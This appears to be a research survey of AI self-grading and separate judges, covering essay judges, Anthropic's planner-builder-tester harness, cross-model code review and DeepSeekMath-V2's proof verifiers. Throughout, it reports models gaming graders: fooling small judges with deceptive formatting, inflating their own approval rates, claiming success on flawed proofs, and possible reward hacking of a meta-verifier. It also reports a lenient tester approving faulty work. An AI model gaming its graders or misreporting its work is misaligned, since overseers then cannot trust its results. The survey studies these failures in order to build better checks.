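GPT-4 showed a milder form of the problem. Its marks were also too high, and human marks lagged behind in the middle rounds, but they rose again towards the end. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to model size, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than size. *RLSR* (2025) reports a similar contrast in training, where models quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while GPT-4o was resistant.

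No published study appears to have rerun the essay experiment with newer models. The closest newer evidence is in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which studies training a model on its own verdicts. Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, solved GSM8K problems and earned rewards for solutions it then approved. In the first of five runs, its approval rate on unseen problems rose from 65% to 81%, while its accuracy went from 24.2% to 23.4%. Two other runs gave similar results, and in the remaining two the approval rate fell slightly.

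Qwen3-4B, a model from a different family, also accepted the inflated solutions. In the first run, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35% to 62%. Having Qwen3-4B solve each problem blind fixed this, and its approval rate then matched the true accuracy almost exactly. The reward became accurate, but the solver didn't get better. Its accuracy rose in one of three runs and fell in the other two.

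### Self-preference and real quality

A judge that gives its own work higher marks isn't necessarily biased, because its work may be better. To measure self-preference, researchers need a reference score for the same outputs, from people or an answer key. One simple measure is

$$\text{self-preference} = (\bar s_{\text{own}} - \bar r_{\text{own}}) - (\bar s_{\text{other}} - \bar r_{\text{other}})$$

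where s is the judge's mark, r is the reference mark, and the bars denote averages. Suppose a judge gives its own essays 8.0 and another model's essays 6.5, while human raters give them 7.0 and 6.0. The judge favours its own essays by 1.5 points. Human raters agree with 1.0 of this, which leaves 0.5 as self-preference. Subtracting the second bracket removes general leniency, since a judge that overrates everyone equally has no special fondness for itself.

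The formula uses human ratings as its reference, so if human raters undervalue a plain style that the judge rightly likes, it counts good judgement as bias. Earlier findings also depend on what is being compared. Pan and colleagues cite one study that found limited evidence of models preferring their own answers, and another in which models favoured machine-written answers over human ones more than human raters did. The Red Queen Gödel Machine has to deal with this second kind of bias in reviewers that favour machine-written papers.

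Another approach keeps the text identical and changes only its apparent origin, so quality can't explain the difference. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites an experiment by Tsui on 14 open models without special reasoning training. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. The experiment measured how well models correct errors rather than how they score text.

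By this standard, the essay experiment is weaker evidence of self-preference than it first appears, because the offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones even though its own model had rewritten the essays. If the model generally favored its own prose, those scores should have been higher too.

### Two revision models, one grader

Rao and Callison-Burch describe a loop in which self-preference would be harder to detect. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers. Gemini-3-Flash graded the reviews against ten yes-or-no criteria, one of which penalised misrepresenting the paper. The loop turned failed criteria into feedback, which a revision model used to rewrite Llama's skill, a set of written instructions for the task.

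| Instructions given to Llama | Gemini-3-Flash's score | GPT-5.4-mini's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | |
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Revised once by Gemini-3-Flash | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Revised once by GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | |
| Written by an expert | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Gemini-3-Flash gave almost the same score whether it or GPT-5.4 had revised the instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that this doesn't prove Gemini didn't favour its own revision, because the two arms differed in more than the revision model. Each started from its own sample of reviews, received its own feedback, and ended with newly written reviews and new grades. These differences could have hidden a small preference. Gemini also never graded its own prose, only reviews that Llama had written under its instructions.

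The second grader's scores support the main result, since the revised instructions again beat the vague line. But the gain was only 0.16, compared with 0.38 before, and the revised instructions now scored below the expert's. The loop may have partly adapted to what Gemini scores highly, or the difference may be chance, because GPT-5.4-mini graded a fresh set of reviews. To isolate self-preference, researchers could give both revision models the same reviews and feedback, then have both graders mark the same finished reviews.

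### Three kinds of separation

Developers can separate a judge from a writer by giving it a new prompt, a fresh context or a different model. A new prompt changes the role but keeps the same model and often the same conversation, as in Self-Refine and the online essay judge. With a fresh context, the judge doesn't see the earlier conversation, as with the offline essay judge and the grader in Anthropic's outcomes product. A different model may also remove some shared blind spots, although two models can have learned similar ones. None of these guarantees a strict judge, and Anthropic had to correct the separate tester in its software-building system for being too lenient.

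Each kind of separation requires extra model calls, so a fair test compares it with other uses of the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues ran such a test by having three copies of GPT-3.5 read and debate each other's answers to GSM8K problems. When each method used nine responses, debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among independent answers reached 88.2%.

Song, who was not involved in *Mind the Gap*, tested the other two kinds. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (code, tutorials and scripts for talks) and planted five errors in each. Reviewers looked for the errors, and Song scored each reviewer by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were planted.

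One review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and one in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that chance could explain. An earlier version of the paper claimed a clear advantage for the fresh session, but Song dropped the claim after an audit cast doubt on the records of one same-session run. A second review in the original session, with the first still in view, scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the single fresh review. The language of the reviews also differed between these two conditions, so the choice of session may not explain the whole gap.

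In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) then added reviewers from other companies. One review from Claude in a fresh session plus one from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. But on the 29 pieces with complete records, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which was not a significant difference. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% for a single review when shown the original request, numerically below Claude's review of its own work.

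| What changes for the judge | Comparison at an equal number of calls or responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or role | Debate among copies against a majority vote, by Huang and colleagues | Voting won |
| Context | Fresh session against original session, one review each, by Song | No significant difference |
| Model | Mixed pair against two fresh reviews from the writer's model, by Song | Mixed pair found more errors |
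| Model | Mixed pair against two reviews from GPT-5.4, by Song | No significant difference |

Song's results need independent replication. An automatic matcher, which nobody checked by hand, decided whether a complaint referred to a planted error, and it could count a match based on the line number alone. It may also have missed matches in the many fresh Claude reviews written in English, because it compared their words with Korean descriptions. Equal numbers of reviews may also require different amounts of computation.

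Song's comparisons also use the whole budget for reviewing, though a developer could use it for more drafts. Madaan and colleagues came closer to testing that choice. Human raters preferred one refined ChatGPT output to all four unrefined samples, but refinement could take up to nine calls, while the samples took four. In the essay experiment, five rounds took ten calls. An equal-budget test could use ten calls for five independent rewrites and five gradings in fresh contexts. Human raters could then compare the highest-scoring rewrite with the essay from the loop.

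## Planner, builder and tester: Anthropic's software-building system

The judge in the essay experiment could only read, but a judge of software can also run the product to see whether it works. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes two systems at Anthropic that use this advantage. The first designs web pages, and the second, which grew out of it, turns a request of a few sentences into a complete application. Both run on Claude models and use a separate agent as the scorer. Rajasekaran, an engineer, reports a series of trials rather than a controlled experiment, but is frank about what went wrong.

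### Grading web pages

Without special instructions, Claude tends to design pages that work but look plain, and it praises them when asked to grade its own work. Rajasekaran gave the grading to a second agent and wrote four criteria for that agent to use.

| Criterion | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and images that combine into one distinct mood |
| Originality | Deliberate choices; stock components and familiar AI patterns, such as purple gradients over white cards, fail |
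| Craft | Consistent spacing, readable contrast, a clear hierarchy of type |
| Functionality | Users can find the main actions and finish a task without guessing |

Design quality and originality counted for more than craft and functionality, where Claude already did well. The post doesn't give the weights, but the choice makes sense because a criterion that nearly every candidate passes adds about the same number of points to each and hardly affects which one wins. Putting more weight on Claude's weaker areas also encouraged the builder to take risks.

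The criteria still leave room for interpretation, so the judge's prompt also contained worked examples with detailed score breakdowns. This step, called calibration, shows the judge what a given mark means in practice. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) add in a talk about the same work, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, that the team also used reference websites that matched its taste. According to Rajasekaran, calibration brought the judge's marks closer to the author's preferences and made them drift less from round to round, but the post gives no figures for either effect. The essay judge also had marked examples, yet its scores still rose and diverged from the human scores.

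To grade a page, the judge opened it in a browser through Playwright, a tool that lets a program click, type and take screenshots. It scored the page on each criterion and wrote a critique, and the builder then produced the next version. Each design went through 5 to 15 rounds, and a full run could take four hours. After each round, the builder decided whether to refine the current design or, if the scores weren't improving, start again in a different style.

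The option to start again could change a design completely. Asked for a Dutch art museum's website, the builder had a polished dark landing page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded the page and built a three-dimensional room with a chequered floor and paintings on the walls, where visitors moved between galleries through doorways. A builder that could only edit its latest draft would probably not have produced this design.

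Other evidence suggests that agents can rank web pages much as people do. *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark for web coding, compared three Claude judges with human ratings on 200 samples. Claude Opus 4.5's scores had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with the human scores, at an average cost of $4.66 per evaluation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.02 per evaluation, and its correlations were 0.76 to 0.81. Even a judge with a high correlation could be lenient, since adding two points to every page's score wouldn't change the correlation. The results also don't show how a judge would score a page that a builder had spent ten rounds revising to raise its score.

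In the museum system, the judge's scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off. Rajasekaran generally liked the later versions better, but regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. The designs became more complicated as the builder responded to each critique with something more ambitious. The post doesn't report whether the judge's score peaked at the version Rajasekaran liked best. If it did, the loop only needed to return its highest-scoring version instead of its last. If the judge kept scoring later versions higher, its scores were diverging from Rajasekaran's preferences, and only a person looking through the saved versions could have noticed.

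### Showing the criteria to the builder

The builder saw the same four criteria as the judge. Its first drafts, made before the judge gave any feedback, were noticeably better than pages Claude made without those criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from the rubric itself, which took almost no time to include, while the rounds of grading took hours.

This makes the loop's contribution hard to judge. Comparing the final page with one built without the criteria measures the combined effect of the criteria and the loop. A fair baseline would be a builder that has the criteria but no judge, and Rajasekaran reports no such measurements. The criteria alone can have a large effect, as in *RefineBench*, where seeing the checklist in advance more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate. Hiding the criteria from the builder would repeat the flaw that Huang and colleagues found in one of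 the Self-Refine tasks.

A builder that reads the rubric also responds to phrases that nobody meant as instructions. One version of the criteria said that "the best designs are museum quality", and the pages began to converge on a particular look. The phrase described a high mark for the judge to give, but it also worked as a style request to the builder. Anyone who shows the builder a rubric therefore has to write it as a prompt too. Generating a batch of first drafts under each of two wordings would reveal such an effect before a four-hour run.

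### From a request to a contract

For whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, because an earlier system had needed the user to write a detailed specification. Rajasekaran prompted the planner to be ambitious about features but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a wrong one would carry over into everything the builder based on it.

The builder works in sprints, taking one feature at a time from the specification. At the end of each sprint, it reviews its own work and then hands it to the tester. The tester clicks through the running application as a user would and checks the database and the server's responses.

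A specification that avoids technical detail is too general to test against, so the builder and tester agree on a more specific contract before each sprint. The builder writes a file that proposes what it will build and how the tester can verify it. The tester replies in writing and, as Prabaker and Wilson explain, objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. The two agents exchange files until they agree, and the builder writes code only after that. For one application, the contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria.

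The builder thus helps write the rubric for its own work, so it could propose easy tests. As safeguards, the tester can reject those tests, and the system regularly shows both agents the planner's specification again. Neither safeguard helps when the builder and tester overlook the same requirement, which is more likely when both run on the same model.

There is little evidence on the negotiation itself. *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (2026) tried a similar contract on five tasks. Three of the five plans passed at the first review, which is 60%, though the paper reports 80%. For a blog post, the reviewer noticed that the plan had no step for making charts, and the plan's score rose from 0.70 to 0.88 after revision. For a dashboard, the two agents never agreed, so after three rounds the system went ahead with the builder's latest plan. That case shows that a negotiation needs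 a limit and a rule for what to do if the agents can't agree. The scores rate only the plans, so they don't show that a contract improves the finished work.

At the end of a sprint, the tester in Anthropic's system grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, taking into account the faults it has found. Each criterion has a hard threshold, and the sprint fails if the work falls below any of them. Strong visual design therefore can't make up for bugs, which applications from the earlier systems often had.

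Rajasekaran gives three examples of contract criteria that the tester marked as failed.

| What the contract required | What the tester found |
|---|---|
| Dragging fills a rectangle with the chosen tile | Tiles appeared only where the drag started and ended |
| A user can select and delete the point where a character enters a level | The delete key worked only if two values were set, and clicking the point set one of them |
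| Another program can change the order of animation frames | The server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

The tester traced the second fault to a line of code and proposed a corrected condition, so the builder could repair it without investigating further. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the automated tests of individual components had missed the third fault, and the tester found it only by using the application.

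### The game-maker comparison

To see what the full system added, Rajasekaran gave it and Claude Opus 4.5 working alone the same one-sentence request, with the system running on the same model. The request described a tool for making two-dimensional retro games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the games.

| | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 20 minutes | $9 |
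| Planner, builder and tester | 6 hours | $200 |

The single agent's application looked right at first, but the game characters that appeared on the screen didn't respond to the keyboard. The code that defined them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing visible in the application indicated this fault.

In the full system, the planner expanded the request into ten sprints covering 16 features, including animation, sound and an assistant that designs levels. The resulting games were playable but had some flaws. A character that jumped onto a platform ended up overlapping it, and one level had a wall too high to jump. Neither application indicated that users should create characters before trying to fill a level.

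A playable game is a real difference, but the comparison rests on one run of each design, and the person who built the system judged both results knowing which was which. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three commercial or open coding harnesses on 45 difficult software-repair tasks. At the median, repeating a run with nothing changed altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as switching to another harness. A second run of the single agent might therefore have produced a working game by chance. The study doesn't count against Rajasekaran's design, because none of its comparisons isolated the effect of a separate tester.

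A comparison at equal cost would have to include running the single agent 22 times for $200. If only one such run in ten produced a playable game, and the runs were independent, the chance of getting at least one playable game would be about 90%. Somebody would still have to play all 22 to find it, and it would lack most of the features that the planner added.

The two designs also differ in too many ways to credit the result to any one part. The full system had a planner, design guidance, written criteria, contracts, a tester and over twenty times the budget. The logs are better evidence of the tester's value than the overall comparison, because they record specific faults that the builder had left in its finished work. Prabaker and Wilson present the run as an expensive experiment and don't recommend it as a normal way to build software.

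### Correcting a lenient tester

In early runs, the tester was too lenient, even though it was separate from the builder. It would find a real fault, decide it wasn't a big problem, and approve the work. It also tested obvious actions rather than unusual ones, so it missed subtler faults. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that a human tester would have disputed and rewrote its instructions to prevent them. The tester still missed small layout problems and faults in features that took many clicks to reach.

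Rajasekaran found this much easier than making the builder critical of its own work. Prabaker and Wilson report that the team tried giving the tester a record of the builder's reasoning but preferred a short structured handoff, because the builder's misplaced confidence could influence the tester's verdict. Similarly, in the essay experiment, the judge that hadn't seen the conversation gave marks closer to the human ones.

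However, correcting a tester by reading its logs can easily make it reject more work without making it any better at telling good work from bad. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, shows that among newer models, a much stricter reviewer can be no better at making this distinction. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of wrong work and rejected 7.8% of correct work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4% of wrong work but also rejected 58.4% of correct work.

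If half of the submitted work is correct, the arithmetic for the generation-verification gap implies that 54% of the work Opus 5.5 accepts is correct, compared with 51% for Astra. Astra's strictness barely raises that share above half because Astra rejects correct work nearly as often as faulty work. A developer who looks only for faults that the tester excused will see the tester become stricter and may mistake that for greater accuracy.

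### Removing parts for a stronger model

Every part of such a system rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and Rajasekaran points out that a new model can make that assumption false. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish when its context window seemed nearly full, so the earlier system regularly cleared the window and started a fresh agent with handoff notes. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't rush in this way, so the resets became unnecessary and the game-maker run didn't use them.

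The release of Claude Opus 4.6 gave Rajasekaran a reason to simplify the system further. A first attempt cut it back drastically but couldn't match the original's results, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time, starting with the sprints, because the new model could keep a long build coherent without them. Testing moved from the end of every sprint to the end of the build. The planner stayed because without it, the builder started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

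The simplified system then built a browser-based music production program, again from a one-sentence request. The run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70.

| Phase | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First test | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second test | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
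| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third test | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

In the first test, the tester praised the design but found that several central features were display-only. Users couldn't move sound clips along the timeline, for example, and the instruments had no control panels. In the second test, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. By the end, the program had a working arrangement view and mixer, and its built-in assistant could put together a short song from written requests. Claude can't hear, so the tester could operate every control but couldn't tell how the result sounded. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the people who listened thought the program was well made but the music was poor. Including musical quality in a rubric is of little use if the scorer can't check it.

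Rajasekaran concludes that a tester is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. Most of the builds were near that limit for Opus 4.5, and the tester found significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more alone, so the tester became unnecessary for some tasks but still helped with the parts that remained difficult.

For the music program, the three tests cost $10.39 in total, about 8% of the bill, while the two rounds of repairs cost $42.77. If the first build had been sound, a single test would have added about $3 to a bill of $71. A final test is therefore worth its small cost even for a task the builder usually gets right, provided the tester doesn't raise false alarms, which would trigger expensive and unnecessary repairs.

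Prabaker and Wilson recommend the complete pattern mainly for new products, because the tester would have to learn an existing product's technologies and design conventions. They also warn that the tester's scores can show progress within one product but are a poor way to compare different products.

### Outcomes, the commercial version

Anthropic now sells a rubric-graded loop called Outcomes as part of Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers. Outcomes produced the charging brief in the opening section. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Outcomes added up to 10 points to the success rate of a standard prompting loop and helped most with the hardest problems. It also reports that task success improved by 8.4% for generating Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations.

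The larger gains on harder problems agree with Rajasekaran's experience, but the numbers are hard to interpret. They come from internal tests, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, the success rate without Outcomes, or the extra cost. "Up to" also refers to the best result rather than the average.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the grader. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, which announced the service's launch in April 2026, credited the whole service with the same improvement of up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop in tests of file generation. If both announcements describe the same tests, some of the gain may come from other parts of the service.

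Customers' results don't settle the question. Wisedocs, which uses Outcomes to grade document reviews against its own guidelines, reports that reviews now run 50% faster while still meeting its standards. The 50% figure measures speed, and the announcement doesn't say what the company used before.

### Independent tests of a separate reviewer

No outside group appears to have removed only the tester from Rajasekaran's system and measured the difference with newer models. The closest attempt to repeat the work is a hobby project by ridermw, a developer who rebuilt the three-agent design to check the post's claims. The project used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and ran each design once on each of five coding tasks.

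The three-agent version passed four tasks and the single agent passed three, but the three-agent version took 1.8 times as long. The extra pass was for adding live notifications to a web application. The builder got this right on its first attempt, so the tester's feedback can't explain the extra pass, though the planner's specification or luck might. On another task, the tester gave 8 out of 10 for functionality to code that passed 11 of 22 tests. ridermw also found no consistent advantage in the three-agent version's first drafts, which scored well below the single agent's work on two tasks, although inconsistent grading could explain that gap.

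*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a larger comparison with five newer models. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. Starace compared a single agent with two more structured designs. One had a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and the other had a planner and an executor but no rater.

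On the harder questions, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, the best design outscored the single agent, which did worst, by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the design around them, but Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most. This is contrary to the change that Rajasekaran saw between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The design with a rater had no such advantage over the single agent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

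These results support planning more strongly than rating. For Opus and Sonnet, the design without a rater also clearly beat the single agent, and the margins of error for the two structured designs overlapped. Gemini's most accurate design on the harder questions also had no rater. The case for planning is still uncertain, because the single agent had a different set of tools. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode, which may have made a written plan more useful.

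Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the review step on its own in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 recent programming-contest problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. Hidden tests determined whether the final program was correct. The table shows the share of correct programs and the average cost per problem.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
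|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4%, $0.23 | 91.4%, $0.39 | 82.8%, $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6%, $0.19 | 89.7%, $0.44 | 84.5%, $0.31 |

Review improved GPT-5.5's drafts, which often failed, but had no effect on Opus's drafts or made them worse. As a reviewer, Opus repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke 5, while GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Opus's and broke 13. This supports the view that a reviewer's value depends on how hard the task is for the writer. It also shows that an unnecessary review can ruin work that was already correct.

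Unlike Anthropic's tester, the reviewers in this experiment couldn't run the code, and they returned a finished program instead of a verdict. A tester that ran both versions and kept the original unless the revision did better might have avoided many of the 13 losses.

Opus working alone was slightly more accurate than Opus reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, and it cost about half as much. On these problems, a developer with access to both models would have done better to have Opus, the stronger model, write the program and to skip the review.

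## Grading mathematical proofs and checking the grader: DeepSeekMath-V2

Nobody can test a proof written in ordinary prose by running it like a program, so a grader has to read it and decide whether each step follows from the ones before. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a language model to do this grading. They also trained a second scorer to check the first one's reasons, and used the grades to train a model that writes proofs.

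Earlier methods of training models in mathematics mostly rewarded correct final answers. A program can easily check an answer against a key, but a model can reach the right answer through a bad argument or errors that cancel out. This reward also doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion. Models trained this way often judge a proof valid even when it has obvious logical flaws.

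### Three grades for a whole proof

The rubric has only three levels.

| Grade | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every step is correct and clearly shown |
| 0.5 | The argument is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details |
| 0 | The proof has a fatal error or a severe gap, or doesn't address the problem |

Another rule requires the generator to prove any result it cites from a paper. Otherwise, it could get full marks by citing a theorem that restates the problem.

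The same rubric applies to every problem, and the scorer is given no model solution. This suits open problems, which have no known solution. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small proof-writing model, instead uses a separate seven-point scheme for each problem, written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One such scheme gives one point for a certain inequality and four for showing that a sequence is bounded. A scheme like this can reward partial progress that the three-level rubric would grade 0, but it may undervalue a proof that takes a route the scheme doesn't cover.

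### Right grades for invented reasons

To train the scorer, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an existing DeepSeek model write and refine proofs. Mathematicians graded a random sample of these proofs with the rubric. The scorer then learned by reinforcement learning. For each proof, it wrote an analysis of any faults and gave a grade, which earned the reward

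$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Here s is the experts' grade and s′ is the scorer's. The format term is 1 if the response contains the required parts and 0 otherwise.

This reward does not depend on whether the reported faults exist. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the experts grade it 0. A scorer that also gives 0 earns the full reward, even if it misses the division and objects to a valid induction step instead. In an improvement loop, the generator would then rewrite the induction step and leave the faulty division in place.

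Shao and colleagues therefore added a second scorer, called a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the first scorer's analysis, and judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported faults are unfounded, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real, the wording is accurate and the grade fits. Mathematicians scored a set of analyses this way to provide training data. Checking reported faults is easier than finding them from scratch, because each one points to a particular place in the proof.

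The second scorer's mark then multiplies the first scorer's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

For a correctly formatted analysis of a proof that experts graded 0, the possible rewards include these:

| First scorer's analysis | Score term | Second scorer's mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real fault, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the real fault and an invented one, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
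| Names only an invented fault, gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no fault, gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The odd-looking last row follows from an explicit instruction that the second scorer must accept the fault analysis in any report that finds no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. The scorer that wrote the report still earns nothing here, but only because the experts' grade contradicts its own.

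The average quality score of the first scorer's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96 when its reward included the second scorer's mark, while its grades stayed equally accurate. However, the second scorer supplied both averages, and training had rewarded the first scorer for high marks from it. Some of the rise could be reward hacking, and only experts marking both sets of analyses could rule that out.

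In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence that scorers often give bad reasons for correct verdicts. They had mathematicians with doctoral training annotate the errors in 888 proofs written by language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts' annotations. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

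Kong and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a scorer in two ways. Rewarding only the verdict produced a scorer that rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, and rewarding the reasons as well raised this to 72.1%. Both versions accepted about 66% of valid proofs. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference is a handful of proofs at most. Their reason-checker also had the experts' annotations to compare against, whereas DeepSeek's second scorer has to judge whether a fault is real without such a reference.

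### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

At first, the generator's reward was simply the scorer's grade. But when Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the separate scorer easily found faults. They then made self-assessment part of the training. After each proof, the generator had to write an analysis in the scorer's format and grade itself, and its reward became

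$$R = R_{\text{format}}(Y,Z)\,\big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

Y is the proof and Z is the self-assessment. R_Y, also written s, is the scorer's grade for the proof, and s′ is now the grade the generator gives its own proof. The score term again measures how close the two grades are. The meta term grades whether the faults listed in the self-assessment are real, and the format term is 1 if both parts have the required form.

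The scorer grades a proof with a small gap 0.5. If the generator names the gap and gives itself 0.5, it earns 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62. If it claims the proof is perfect, its self-assessment is off by half a point, and it earns 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.50. The meta term doesn't lower this reward, because a report of no faults passes.

| Scorer's grade for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
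|---|---|---|
| 1 | No faults, grade 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Names the real gap, grade 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | No faults, grade 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Names the real fault, grade 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | No faults, grade 1 | 0.00 |

For any given flawed proof, the generator earns a higher reward by admitting the flaw than by hiding it. It still can't do well by writing bad proofs and admitting they are bad, since a failed proof with an honest self-assessment earns less than half as much as a half-right proof falsely described as perfect. Fixing a half-right proof whose flaw was admitted raises the reward from 0.62 to 1.00, so the generator gains most by looking for flaws and fixing them before it finishes.

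"Accurate" here means in agreement with the scorer. If the scorer misses a real gap and grades the proof 1, a generator that reports the gap and grades its own proof 0.5 receives 0.88, while a generator that also misses the gap receives 1.00. The formula can therefore train the generator to miss the same errors as the scorer.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely used this reward design to train Nvidia's Nemotron models, but dropped the self-assessment term by setting the two weights to 1 and 0. Their system still reached the gold-medal threshold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Neither team reports training the same model with and without the term, so it's unclear how much the term helps.

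### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improves, the generation-verification gap shrinks unless the scorer improves too, which requires new graded proofs. Shao and colleagues first ran the scorer several times on each proof to help human graders find faults. In the last two training iterations, they replaced the human graders with this procedure:

1. The scorer analyses the proof n times independently.
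2. The second scorer checks each analysis that reports faults m times, and a majority vote decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade. If no reported fault survives, it gets 1. In any other case, the proof goes to a human expert or out of the data.

Suppose a proof has one subtle fatal flaw, and each analysis has a 20% chance of finding it. The procedure uses 16 analyses and requires two valid ones, and the second scorer makes no mistakes. There is an 86% chance that at least two analyses find the flaw, so the proof usually gets the right label. There is an 11% chance that exactly one finds it, in which case the proof goes to an expert or is dropped from the data, and a 3% chance that none does, in which case the proof is labeled sound.

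Extra scoring thus turns an unreliable scorer into a fairly reliable labeller, as long as its misses are random. If the scorer always misses a certain flaw, a proof with that flaw enters the training data with a grade of 1, and the next scorer learns to accept similar proofs. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also pairs proof writing with a grader that changes over time.

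### Competition results

The competition results came from a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 gradings before any revision. In each later round, it took the 64 proofs with the highest average grades, paired each with eight analyses, preferring those that reported faults, and wrote one revised proof from each pair. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 gradings or after 16 rounds, and mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proof.

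| Competition | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results reach gold-medal level. The Putnam result, 118 out of 120, beats the best human score of 90. None was an official entry. All three contests were over before the paper appeared, so the model's training text may have included solutions.

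On 91 easier problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics tested, without any revision. But its own final scorer graded the proofs, which gave its generator an advantage because the generator had been trained on grades from a similar scorer.

An official jury has since graded solutions produced with the search procedure, knowing that a language model had written them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that another DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale, scored 86% with this procedure on the December 2025 Putnam competition. That would place it among the top three human participants. The result is good evidence for the search procedure, though it doesn't test DeepSeekMath-V2's own weights. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same procedure with a much smaller Nvidia model, starting from 128 proofs per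 problem.

### Proof writing in 2026

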